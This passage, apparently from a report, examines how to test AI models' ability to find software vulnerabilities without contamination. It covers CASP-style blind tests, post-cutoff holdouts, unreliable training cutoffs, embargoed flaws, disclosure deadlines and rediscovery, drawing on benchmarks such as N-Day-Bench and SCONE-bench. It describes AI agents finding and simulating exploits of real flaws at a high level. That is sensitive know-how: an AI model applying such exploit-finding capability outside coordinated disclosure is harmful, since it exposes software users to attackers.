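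| Laboratories keep the structure confidential until modelling ends | Everyone who knows the flaw keeps it confidential until the runs end | Partly, because users stay exposed in the meantime |
| Organisers release the sequence without the structure | Testers release the code, at one fixed version, without the answer key | Yes |
| Expert groups may choose a method after seeing the sequence | Testers fix the model, harness and budget before release | No, a vulnerability test needs the stricter rule |
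| Predictions lock at a deadline | Reports lock at a deadline | Yes |
| A group submits up to five ranked models | A model submits a limited number of ranked reports | Yes, if the limit leaves room for several real flaws |
| Organisers cancel a target whose structure leaks | Testers drop a target whose fix or advisory appears early | Yes |
| Assessors do not compete in what they assess or know whose entries they score | The same | Yes |
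| Assessors compare each model with the experimental structure | Assessors compare each report with the answer key | Partly, because an unlisted finding may be correct |
| Organisers publish all results, including failures | The same | Yes |
| Most structures become public | The answer key becomes public | Only once a fix is available |

### What carries over

CASP gets its targets from outside suppliers. In 2024, 56 groups in 15 countries supplied the 101 targets, so no entrant could have chosen many of them to suit its own method. A developer that picks the software for its own vulnerability test could favour programs on which its model does well, even without meaning to. People who report flaws already expect public credit, so an offer like CASP's co-authorship might attract some of them as suppliers.

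CASP's rule on assessors bars developers from scoring entries but lets them advise. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, for example, sits on its scientific advisory board, whose members do not score entries. A vulnerability test could likewise take advice from Anthropic or OpenAI about what to measure, as long as neither company judged the reports. CASP also had two teams assess the RNA entries independently in 2024, and a second team would be valuable in a vulnerability test wherever deciding whether a flaw is real takes judgement.

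Vulnerability research probably needs CASP's rule of publishing failures more than any other. A list of flaws that a tool has found leaves out the programs in which it found none. Research on RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complex shapes, shows how misleading successes can be when nobody records the failures. By 2024 several papers had claimed that deep learning could compute RNA structures. But the deep-learning methods that entered CASP in 2022 did worse than traditional ones, and in 2024, with 42 RNA targets, the best deep-learning methods were still no better. John Moult, who founded CASP with Krzysztof Fidelis, told Chen that without such clear results the field would have stayed with some fashionable ideas for years.

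Vulnerability testers can also copy how CASP compares one round with the next. Each round uses new targets, so scores may rise because the targets were easier. The assessors suspected that this explained some of the improvement on protein complexes between 2022 and 2024. Running an old method on the new targets helps show whether they were easier, and the 2024 results include scores for a public server running AlphaFold2, which dates from 2020. If vulnerability testers keep an older model available and run it on every new set of software, they can separate progress in the models from changes in the targets.

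But although a test made of proteins that AlphaFold3 gets wrong is good at separating the best methods, its average score greatly understates how well they do on ordinary proteins. Similarly, if testers select software in which current models find no flaws, the results can be used to rank new models but not to estimate how often any of them would find a flaw in a typical program.

An unpublished structure may closely resemble a published one, so a predictor can still do well on a blind target by relying on that resemblance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that RNA predictions were almost all poor when no related structure was available as a template. For proteins that take several shapes, it was hard to judge whether the best entries had relied on similar structures in the archive. CASP responds by asking for targets unrelated to known structures. Vulnerability testers could record how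 closely each flaw resembles public ones, then report scores separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

### What does not carry over

CASP suits protein structure because there is usually a definite answer. Each entry is a complete structure, and assessors can measure how far it is from the experimental one. A program, by contrast, contains an unknown number of flaws, and the answer key lists only those that somebody has found. Suppose the key for an image library lists two flaws, and a model reports both of them plus three others. Those three could be false alarms or new discoveries, so assessors have to investigate each one before they can calculate the model's precision.

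CASP has a mild form of this problem. Some proteins move between several shapes, and experiments may capture only a few of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that a predicted shape that matches none of the observed ones may still be real. Even for ordinary targets, the experimental structure may need revision. In 2024 an assessor used the computed models to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. Such cases are exceptions for proteins, but a large program quite likely contains an unlisted flaw, like the nine zero-days found in the CyberGym runs.

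Secrecy also does much less harm with protein structures than with vulnerabilities. A laboratory that holds back a structure for a few months delays other researchers and risks losing credit for the discovery. When testers hold back a vulnerability, people keep running the faulty software, and an attacker may find the same flaw. A vulnerability test should therefore fit within an embargo that the maintainers need anyway.

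In the 2020 round, CASP published the servers' predictions soon after each deadline, which let other groups build on them. But a correct vulnerability report can help an attacker as soon as it exists, even if the testers did not know about the flaw, so testers also have to store the reports securely and pass new findings to the maintainers.

Publishing the answer key can do the same harm even after a fix is released, because attackers can act before all users have installed it, as the BeyondTrust case suggests. CASP scores predictions of structures that laboratories can keep confidential afterwards. As a similar compromise, vulnerability testers could publish the scores first and release each answer once most users have installed the fix. In the meantime, they would have to give independent assessors the full key so that readers had reason to believe the scores.

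### Freeze, release, reveal

The central rule for a prospective blind test is to fix the model, harness and budget before releasing the target, and to release the target before the answer appears.

CASP enforces only part of this order. It locks the predictions, but an expert group can look at a sequence before deciding how to approach it. That is reasonable for CASP, which measures what a group can achieve by any honest means. But developers and governments need to know what a particular model can do, so the model must not change once its developer has seen the questions.

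The harness matters for the same reason. The winning system in 2026, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their results, so its score measures the whole system, not any one engine. A vulnerability discovery score likewise measures a model together with its tools and prompts. Someone who has seen the target could give away much of the answer by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as advice to check how the program handles compressed files.

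The budget includes the number of attempts, the time and the computing power. Testers have to set it before the first run, because almost any model will eventually look capable if they can keep adding attempts until it succeeds.

Suppose that a researcher privately reports a flaw in a compression library in February, and the maintainers plan to publish a fix in April. A test could run as follows:

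1. On 1 March the developer freezes the model, and the testers record its version, the harness and the budget. They publish a hash of that record, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed the file later.
2. On 8 March they give the model the library's code. The run has no internet access, and the reports lock on 15 March.
3. In April the maintainers publish the fix and the advisory, and assessors who do not know which model wrote which report compare the reports with the answer.

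If the fix became public on 20 March instead, the test would be unaffected, because the reports were already locked. If it became public on 10 March, the frozen model could not have trained on it, but the people running the test might read it and intervene. CASP would cancel the target in that case, and vulnerability testers should do the same unless their logs show that nobody intervened. If the fix had become public in February, before the freeze, the developer could have trained the model on it, and the target would be unsuitable for a prospective test.

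The April disclosure also makes the target unusable for testing models trained later. CASP has accepted this limitation from the beginning, collecting about 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds. Developers replace AI models within months, so a round every two years would be too slow. A vulnerability test would do better to accept targets continuously, as CASP ROLL did.

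## Testing on vulnerabilities disclosed after the training cutoff

CASP depends on laboratories willing to keep a structure secret for a few months. People testing AI vulnerability discovery can often do without such partners, because software projects announce new flaws every day and a model cannot have trained on an advisory published after its training ended. They can use a temporal holdout, which is a test set made only of vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff.

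The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose vulnerabilities whose advisories appeared after the cutoff.
2. Find the commit that fixed each one, and retrieve the code as it stood just before that commit.
3. Give the model this code, without the later history or any internet access, and let it search within a fixed budget.
4. Compare the model's report with the advisory.

Testing on recently disclosed vulnerabilities takes little work, since the maintainers have already confirmed the flaws and written the fixes, and it doesn't require leaving users exposed. But the answers are public by the time of the run, so testers should settle the harness and the budget before they choose the flaws. Otherwise, they may let hints into the prompt.

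### N-Day-Bench

Winfunc Research runs a test of this kind, called N-Day-Bench, with new vulnerabilities every month. For each case, a curator turns the advisory into an answer key. The model under test, called the finder, gets 24 steps in a command-line shell to explore the code and then reports what it found. A judge scores the report against the key.

The blog AI Beat describes the run of 13 April 2026. Winfunc scanned 1,000 entries in GitHub's security advisory database, accepted 47 of them, and gave five models the same harness and context.

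| Model | Score, April 2026 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.93 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.13 | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.95 | 3.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.18 | 6.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.50 | 15.43 |

With only 47 cases, most of these differences could be due to chance. If every case were scored simply as right or wrong, a score of 80 would have a standard error of about six points, which is more than the gap between first and third place. Partial credit would reduce that error somewhat, while judging errors add to it. The 15-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to attribute to chance.

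The April run also did not measure false alarms, because every piece of code the models examined contained a known flaw. A model that reported problems everywhere would face little penalty. According to AI Beat, the benchmark's creator acknowledged the gap and promised to fill it in a later run.

According to the blog, using real advisories is a strength because they include many mundane mistakes that researchers rarely write papers about. That is a fair point, but Winfunc rejected 95% of the advisories it scanned, and the remaining 47 may over-represent certain kinds of flaw or project.

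### Which date counts

Many testers, including Yang and colleagues, sort vulnerabilities by their official disclosure dates. *JavaVulBench* does the same with CVE records, and its users are expected to report the score on the newer vulnerabilities alongside the overall score.

A public fix, a bug report or a message to a project's mailing list can reveal a vulnerability months before its formal disclosure. Lee and colleagues divided SEC-bench by the date on which an organisation reserved each CVE number. That date is usually the more cautious choice, but it isn't safe either, because maintainers can publish a fix even earlier.

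A flaw is leak-free for a particular model only if it meets this condition:

**earliest public trace of the flaw > latest data used in any stage of training**

To find when a flaw first became public, testers have to search the project's commits, bug tracker and mailing lists as well as the advisory and the CVE record. They should also check other projects, because programmers often copy a library into their own product. A flaw that the product's maintainers announce in 2026 may have had a public fix in the original library since 2024. The training cutoff covers pretraining and all later training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains the model further by rewarding good results.

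*Sifting the Noise* (2026) comes closer to this rule than most. It describes AI agents that decide which warnings from a conventional code scanner are genuine. Its contamination check used vulnerabilities in five projects, selected by the dates of the commits rather than the CVE records. Both the vulnerable and the fixing commits came 10 to 12 months after the model's known cutoff, which allows for considerable error in that date. The agent still achieved an F1 of 95.5%. However, five projects is a small sample, and sorting a scanner's warnings is easier than finding flaws without one.

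Suppose a tester wants to use a flaw in an archive library to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The flaw and its dates are invented, but the model's dates below are the real ones that *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | The maintainers publish the fix (invented) |
| 30 April | GPT-6 Astra's stated knowledge cutoff |
| 4 May | An organisation reserves a CVE number (invented) |
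| 9 June | The advisory and the CVE record appear (invented) |
| 6 August | Latest collection date that OpenAI gives for some of the training data |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model |

The flaw counts as post-cutoff if dated by its CVE record, which appeared 40 days after the stated cutoff, or by the CVE's reservation date. It doesn't count if dated by its fix, because the corrected lines were public ten days before the cutoff and OpenAI could have collected them along with the rest of the project.

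If the maintainers had published the fix on 20 May instead, every date for the flaw would fall after the stated cutoff. The flaw would still fail the leak-free condition, because OpenAI collected some of its data as late as August. The August date applies to only part of the data, so only a flaw with no public trace before 3 September would meet the condition beyond reasonable doubt.

Dates can also be too imprecise to show whether a vulnerability was disclosed after the cutoff. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which introduces the KEX-bench benchmark, handles this sensibly. If a developer gives only the month of a cutoff, the benchmark excludes every vulnerability from that month. If the developer gives a day, it counts vulnerabilities published on that day as already known.

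AI developers now find many vulnerabilities with their own systems and have the transcripts before anyone else knows about the flaws. If a developer trains its next model on these transcripts, the model could learn the answer to a test even when the flaw was disclosed after the training cutoff. Testers should therefore exclude flaws that the model's own developer discovered, or get the developer to confirm that it did not train the model on those transcripts.

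### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

The date of a model's last training data is harder to establish than the date a vulnerability was disclosed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

Anthropic, unusually, gives both a reliable knowledge cutoff (February 2025) and a training data cutoff (July 2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who used the earlier date would include vulnerabilities disclosed in the following five months, which the model may have trained on.

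Outsiders can estimate a cutoff by questioning a model about dated events and finding when its answers get worse. Li and colleagues did so with multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They looked for the month in which a model's accuracy settled at its lower level. That month was June 2026 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, four months after Sol's stated cutoff of 16 February and two months after Astra's. When they resampled the questions, the estimate for Astra hardly moved, but the estimate for Sol varied between March and June. The estimates for three other models matched their stated cutoffs to the month, and Li and colleagues found no stated cutoff for the four Qwen models in the study.

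The idea that a model's real cutoff can differ from its stated one goes back to *Dated Data* (2024). The paper estimated a separate "effective cutoff" for each source in the training data by testing how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from different dates. It attributed the mismatches to the large amount of old material in recent web crawls and to developers' failure to remove many of the duplicates. Training data collected up to June may therefore represent a website mostly as it was a year or two earlier.

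Later work found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about news events and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches only the second drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the drops may correspond to different stages of training, such as a first round on general data followed by selective updates.

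If training data is thin before the cutoff, it will lack many of the "old" flaws, so comparing old flaws with new ones understates the effect of memory. Stray data from after the cutoff is worse, because it lets the model answer parts of the holdout from memory. Fine-tuning could easily introduce such data. Suppose a developer trained a model on general text up to January and then fine-tuned it on security reports up to June. Testing the model with questions about the news would suggest a January cutoff, even though its training had covered the spring's vulnerabilities well.

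Coverage also varies by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Li and colleagues measured a boundary of March 2026 for questions about market movements and August 2026 for questions about economic policy. Neither they nor Pęzik and colleagues asked about security. A tester could write similar questions from dated advisories, and one correct answer about a June advisory would be enough to rule out using June flaws in the test. Wrong answers would prove much less, because the measured boundary is an average and a model may know individual facts from well after it.

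A model's answer about its own training cutoff is unreliable. When asked, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, while Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023 and list July 2024 as the developer's date. They also warn that developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, so a refusal does not show that the model lacks the information.

A company may also change a model it hosts. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which discusses tests of AI agents that attack computer systems, lists provider updates and changes in what a model's name refers to among the factors that evaluators cannot control. If a name that referred to a March version later refers to a September one, the newer version may have been trained on the vulnerabilities in the test. Testers should therefore request a specific dated version where the provider offers one, and record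 when they ran the test.

For outsiders who do not know when training ended, the safest substitute is the release date of the model version being tested. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this date a strict upper bound, because the great majority of providers do not change a version after releasing it. However, a provider can add later facts to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a hosted model.

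This rule reduces the number of available test cases. It discards about four months of vulnerabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and nearly eight months for Claude Haiku 4.5 if the tester starts from the reliable-knowledge date. The loss should shrink if stated cutoffs keep moving closer to release dates, as they had been by 2025.

Better disclosure would recover some of the lost months. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has an entry for the latest date of data collection, which is more useful to a tester than a knowledge cutoff. But AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* examined 80 such summaries and found vague and incomplete information. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so the summaries may improve.

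### Reading a drop after the cutoff

Testers who cannot verify a model's training cutoff sometimes compare its scores on flaws from before and after the cutoff. If the model does much worse on the later flaws, they suspect that it remembered the earlier ones. Level scores do not reliably show that the test is clean, though these testers take them as evidence that it is.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that the wording of the questions can create or remove the drop in accuracy after the training cutoff. They had a language model turn theorems from 26 months of mathematics and physics preprints into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. Eight models attempted the problems. Accuracy did not fall after the cutoffs, and on average it was 2.2 percentage points higher.

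The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers by removing important words from the abstracts. The three models they tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their training cutoffs. Three other models, tested the same way on papers from an earlier benchmark, dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. These drops are modest, but the reasoning problems had shown none.

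Programming problems gave a similar result. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were known to do worse on problems published after their training cutoffs in LiveCodeBench, a set of coding contest problems. When Zhang and colleagues had a model reword the problems without changing the solutions, there was no longer a clear drop.

Their last experiment used Olmo 2, a model with public training data, and 40 papers known to be in that data. A statistical method estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. It ranked the correct paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning problems. The sample is small and the method is approximate. But since all 40 papers were in the training data, a score on the reasoning problems that stayed level across the cutoff could not have shown that the test was free of contamination.

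When asked to find a flaw in a large body of code, a model that trained on the advisory may fail to connect it with the code, because the prompt is worded so differently. Its score on that prompt would then owe little to memory, but a small change, such as adding the project's name or the affected file, might lead it to recall the advisory. Equal scores on flaws disclosed before and after the training cutoff are consistent with this failure to recall, and also with the absence of any leak.

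Changes in difficulty can also mislead in either direction. AI systems now find many of the flaws that projects disclose, so recent holdouts may contain more flaws that models find easily. That could offset any advantage models gain from remembering older flaws.

Li and colleagues had a good way to check for changes in difficulty. They gave the same questions to four older models whose training ended before the period began. Between the first four months and the last four, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 10.1 points and the older models lost 3.9, so harder questions probably caused more than a third of Gemini's decline. GPT-6 Astra lost 50.2 points over the same period, a drop that harder questions are unlikely to explain. Vulnerability testers who keep an older model to compare one round with the next could also use it to check for changes in difficulty, provided that it can find some of the flaws.

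### SCONE-bench

Testing on vulnerabilities disclosed after the training cutoff always leaves some doubt, so Xiao, Killian and colleagues paired it with a search for flaws that nobody had yet reported. They released their benchmark, SCONE-bench, in late 2025 as part of a project by Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. It consists of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has 60 minutes to find a vulnerability in a contract and write a program that profits from it on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so the benchmark measures discovery and exploitation together.

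Ten models, given eight attempts at each of the 405 contracts, together exploited 207 (51%). To control for memorization, the researchers then counted only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training cutoffs. They took these cutoffs to be 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the contracts attacked after the cutoffs (55.8%), for simulated proceeds of up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its cutoff.

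The date of the attack is a better choice here than the date of a catalogue entry, because a theft on a public blockchain is visible at once and is often the first public sign of the flaw. The training cutoffs are less reliable. OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* quotes an earlier wording of the announcement, which gave March 2025 as the latest cutoff for all the models. Moving the date to June for Opus 4.5 reduced its holdout from 34 contracts to 20. If some of the training data was even later, as it was for Claude Haiku 4.5, the holdout should have been even smaller. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some risk of contamination remains.

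This is why they added the second part. On 3 October 2025 they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no vulnerabilities that they knew of. Each model made one attempt per contract, and both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. The GPT-5 run cost $3,476. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, an attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000, so the flaw was almost certainly genuine.

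The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. Every contract in the holdout had a known flaw, so the researchers could calculate a success rate, but they could not rule out memory. In the scan, memory of an advisory or an attack is a very unlikely explanation, but nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts were vulnerable, so the two discoveries might be nearly all there was to find or a small fraction of it.

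### How quickly a holdout expires

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 run of an updated SCONE-bench. The researchers could use only attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models they compared, which left a holdout of 12. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, so the success rate could not measure any further improvement, though the researchers could still rank the models by the simulated money they took. With so few attacks, a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate below 80%.

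A holdout can look larger than it is when several models are tested on the same few vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* reports that KEX-bench had 16 results on vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' training cutoffs, but these covered only three distinct vulnerabilities. Pooling the results into one success rate would have counted the same vulnerabilities repeatedly. The authors had no primary source for the cutoff of another model, Kimi K2.5, so they could not sort its results by date.

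N-Day-Bench's April cases expired even faster for some models. All 47 were public by 13 April 2026, before the stated cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The set remains valid for the models it originally tested, but a fair comparison between them and Astra needs flaws newer than the training data of every model involved. The older models then have to run again on the new set, since their April scores come from different flaws. According to *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), even continuously updated collections such as LiveCVEBench only partly address the risk of leakage.

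The fewest eligible vulnerabilities are available when a model is released, which is when people most want a result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after the latest date it had disclosed for the model's training data. Claude Haiku 5.5 has training data up to June 2026 and was released on 7 October, a gap of a little over three months. Outside testers who use the release date as the cutoff start with no vulnerabilities and have to wait for maintainers to announce new ones. A developer that wants a score before release cannot wait, so it needs vulnerabilities that are still secret on the day of the test.

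## Testing on vulnerabilities that are known but not yet public

Testers can score a model before its release if someone shares with them a flaw they have found but not yet announced. The affected software is then an embargoed target, meaning that the testers know about its vulnerability but the public does not. The finder has already confirmed the flaw, so the testers can give the model the public code and compare its report with the finder's.

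Since nobody has published anything about the flaw, the testers don't need to know exactly when the model's training ended. They have to check that the model's developer didn't find it. They also have to work quickly and keep the flaw secret.

### Who could supply the flaws

Maintainers are the obvious people to ask for unpublished vulnerability reports, since they receive them. They would want a promise that the test won't delay the fix or add to their work. In return for the reports, testers could offer to run the models on the proposed fix, since fixes are sometimes incomplete.

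Some maintainers cannot take part. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's security team is not a formal body and so can't sign non-disclosure agreements. Linux distributors learn of many flaws early through a private mailing list called linux-distros, but Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows members to use a report only to get the flaw fixed and, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems. A distributor therefore can't pass a report on for a test, so testers would have to approach whoever found the flaw.

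Bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, have a steady supply of confirmed flaws. Using them in a test would require consent from both the company and the finder. The company would want to control who learns of the flaw, and the finder would want credit and would not want the test to delay payment.

A research team at the AI developer Anthropic has the largest visible supply of these vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,862 of those reported. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check and warns that they may include false positives, so the reviewed group would make a much better answer key.

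These flaws are a biased sample because Claude models found them all. A test built from them would measure how much of Claude's work another model can reproduce. It would give no credit for finding flaws that Claude misses and would be unsuitable for testing Claude itself. Research teams generally want public credit, and a team at a developer may also want to see how rival models score. Testers could reduce the bias by using flaws found by several teams and by people who search by hand.

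Government agencies could supply flaws too, including some that intelligence services keep secret for their own use. They would probably insist on running the models on their own machines and publishing only total scores, which outsiders would have to take on trust.

### Heelan's Linux flaw

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had been searching by hand for flaws in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes how he used one of the flaws he had found to test OpenAI's o3 model. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and it was in the code that handles one kind of login.

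Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, covering the login command, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that opens and closes connections. The prompt asked for use-after-free flaws and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could only read the code. Heelan ran the same prompt 100 times.

The o3 model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. It concluded in 66 runs that there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms, although these three figures add up to 102. When o3 did report a bug, it was right between a fifth and a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan says o3 was two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

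The setup also gave the models considerable help. Heelan told them what kind of flaw to look for. He tried to select code as an automated tool might, one command at a time, but he went down three levels because that depth was needed to include all the relevant code. An automated tool could not have chosen the depth this way without information about the flaw. In a formal test, the testers would have to fix the depth before choosing the target.

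Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the login flaw only once. But in the other reports he noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about, in the code for logging off. This was the zero-day in his title. A marker who checked the reports strictly against the answer key would have counted it as a false alarm. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

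From the report on the new flaw, he also learned that his answer key contained a mistake. The fix he had proposed for the login flaw was insufficient, because a second connection could still use the memory at the wrong moment. When he went back to the first 100 runs, he saw that some of o3's reports contained the same mistake and others did not.

Heelan doesn't say whether the fix for the login flaw was public when he ran the test. This probably matters little, because OpenAI had already released o3 and the model had no internet access, so a fix could have helped it only by entering the training data before the release. A more serious limitation is that he tested o3 on only one target. A hundred runs are enough to estimate fairly well how reliably o3 finds this flaw, but they give almost no idea of how many other flaws it would find.

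### Xint's browser flaw

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The company tested seven generally available models on a critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data, and recorded what each search cost.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| May | The best model searched for 25 hours and missed the flaw | $350 |
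| July | A model found it | $43 |
| September | A model found it in 13 minutes | $4.24 |

The dates are approximate, since Xint places the failed search both in May and "eight months ago". The design has an advantage over N-Day-Bench, the monthly test on newly disclosed flaws, because all the models faced the same flaw, so the fall in cost can't be due to easier questions.

This result covers only one flaw, and another might have shown a much smaller drop in cost or none. The cost of one successful search can also be far below the average cost per success, which includes failed attempts. If each attempt cost $4 and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $40. Xint also sells AI-powered vulnerability discovery and uses the falling cost of attacks in its sales pitch. Even so, some real improvement seems very likely, given the drop from $350 without finding the flaw to about $4 for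 finding it.

### How long a flaw stays secret

The finder of a flaw usually gives the maintainers a deadline, after which the details become public whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in widely used products, allows 90 days. Under the team's "90+30" rule, users get another 30 days to install a fix that arrives before the deadline (Willis, 2025). Anthropic has also allowed 90 days, and it waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

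Anthropic and Google Project Zero are both shortening their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

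Suppose that testers need a week to agree terms and prepare the code, and want to finish a week early in case the fix does. The deadlines then leave them this much time:

| Policy | Deadline | Time left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, and Anthropic until the end of 2026 | 90 days | About 11 weeks |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | 60 days | About 6½ weeks |
| Anthropic from January 2027, less serious flaws | 45 days | About 4½ weeks |
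| Anthropic from January 2027, serious flaws; Project Zero from January 2028 | 30 days | About 2 weeks |
| linux-distros list | 14 days | None |

These are upper limits, because maintainers can publish a fix at any time. Openwall, which runs the linux-distros list, prefers embargoes of less than seven days. According to Openwall (2026), the median embargo for the 139 reports it received from January to October was 6.7 days. Testers could use such a short period only if they had signed the agreements and frozen the models beforehand. The runs needn't take long, as Xint's unsuccessful search lasted 25 hours.

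The kernel's security team will hold a fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, counted from when the fix is ready. The vulnerability can stay private for longer than that, because writing and checking the fix may already have taken weeks.

The extra 30 or 45 days after a patch do not add to the testing time, because anyone running the test could read the patch, which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call "a roadmap to the bug" in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. The end of the delay is a natural date for testers to publish the answer key.

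Finders sometimes let disclosure deadlines pass. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a security company, counted ten Anthropic findings that had passed the 90-day mark without published details. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given maintainers another 30 days to fix overdue serious flaws. A tester might gain time from such delays but shouldn't plan on them.

### How often others find the same flaw

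An embargo on a flaw works only until someone else finds it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often that happened before AI searches were common. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 reported flaws. It estimated that 15 to 20% were found again by someone else within a year, and for Android the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

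The two estimates cover different kinds of flaw. The owners of a private collection want flaws that others will miss, whereas bug hunters often search the same popular programs for the same rewards. An embargoed target is probably more like the flaws that bug hunters find. At the Android rate, a 90-day test would lose a fifth of its targets this way.

Open-source developers now report much more duplication. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked on the public oss-security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI (Stanley 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Clemens Lang of Red Hat replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH, a Linux kernel developer, was seeing duplicates within the few days needed to merge a fix. Bagnall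 estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

The current kernel documentation tells anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) likewise links Anthropic's shorter deadlines to the greater likelihood that others will find the same bug.

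Others think people exaggerate the problem. ROI AI had reported about a dozen issues to OpenStack and said that Stanley had not called any of them invalid or duplicate. Stanley passed on a colleague's objection that searches with hosted models are slow and expensive. Dahlman distinguished a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer from one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. The small overlap between models in the Echo study also suggests that many findings are less obvious than the kernel's rule implies.

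None of these reports gives a rate that testers could use. Bagnall's third has no time limit and comes from one project. The rate also depends on how many people are searching. Heelan's results suggest how many attempts they would need. A flaw that a model finds in 8% of runs has an even chance of being found within about nine runs, and one that it finds in 1% of runs has an even chance within about 69. A few dozen people working separately could make that many attempts in a weekend.

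Rediscovery also makes the remaining set of targets harder over a season, because other people will tend to find the easy flaws first. Testers comparing two models should therefore run both on each target in the same week.

### Fixes, insiders and stored prompts

Kernel developers often fix a flaw publicly and keep only its significance under embargo. An outsider who understands the change can then end the embargo at once. Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that gave ordinary users full control of a machine, went to the linux-distros list on 7 May 2026 with a planned five-day embargo, which lasted about four hours. Openwall generally counts a flaw as public once the fix is in a public repository, with exceptions for fixes that don't look security-related. Testers should be at least as strict and watch the repository throughout the run.

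People who know about the flaw can also reveal it, usually by accident. In a later message, Stanley said that the flood of reports was overwhelming his projects' private process and causing more accidental leaks. Every tester who learns the answer adds to this risk, so it would help if the people running the models knew only which software to examine and a separate assessor held the answer.

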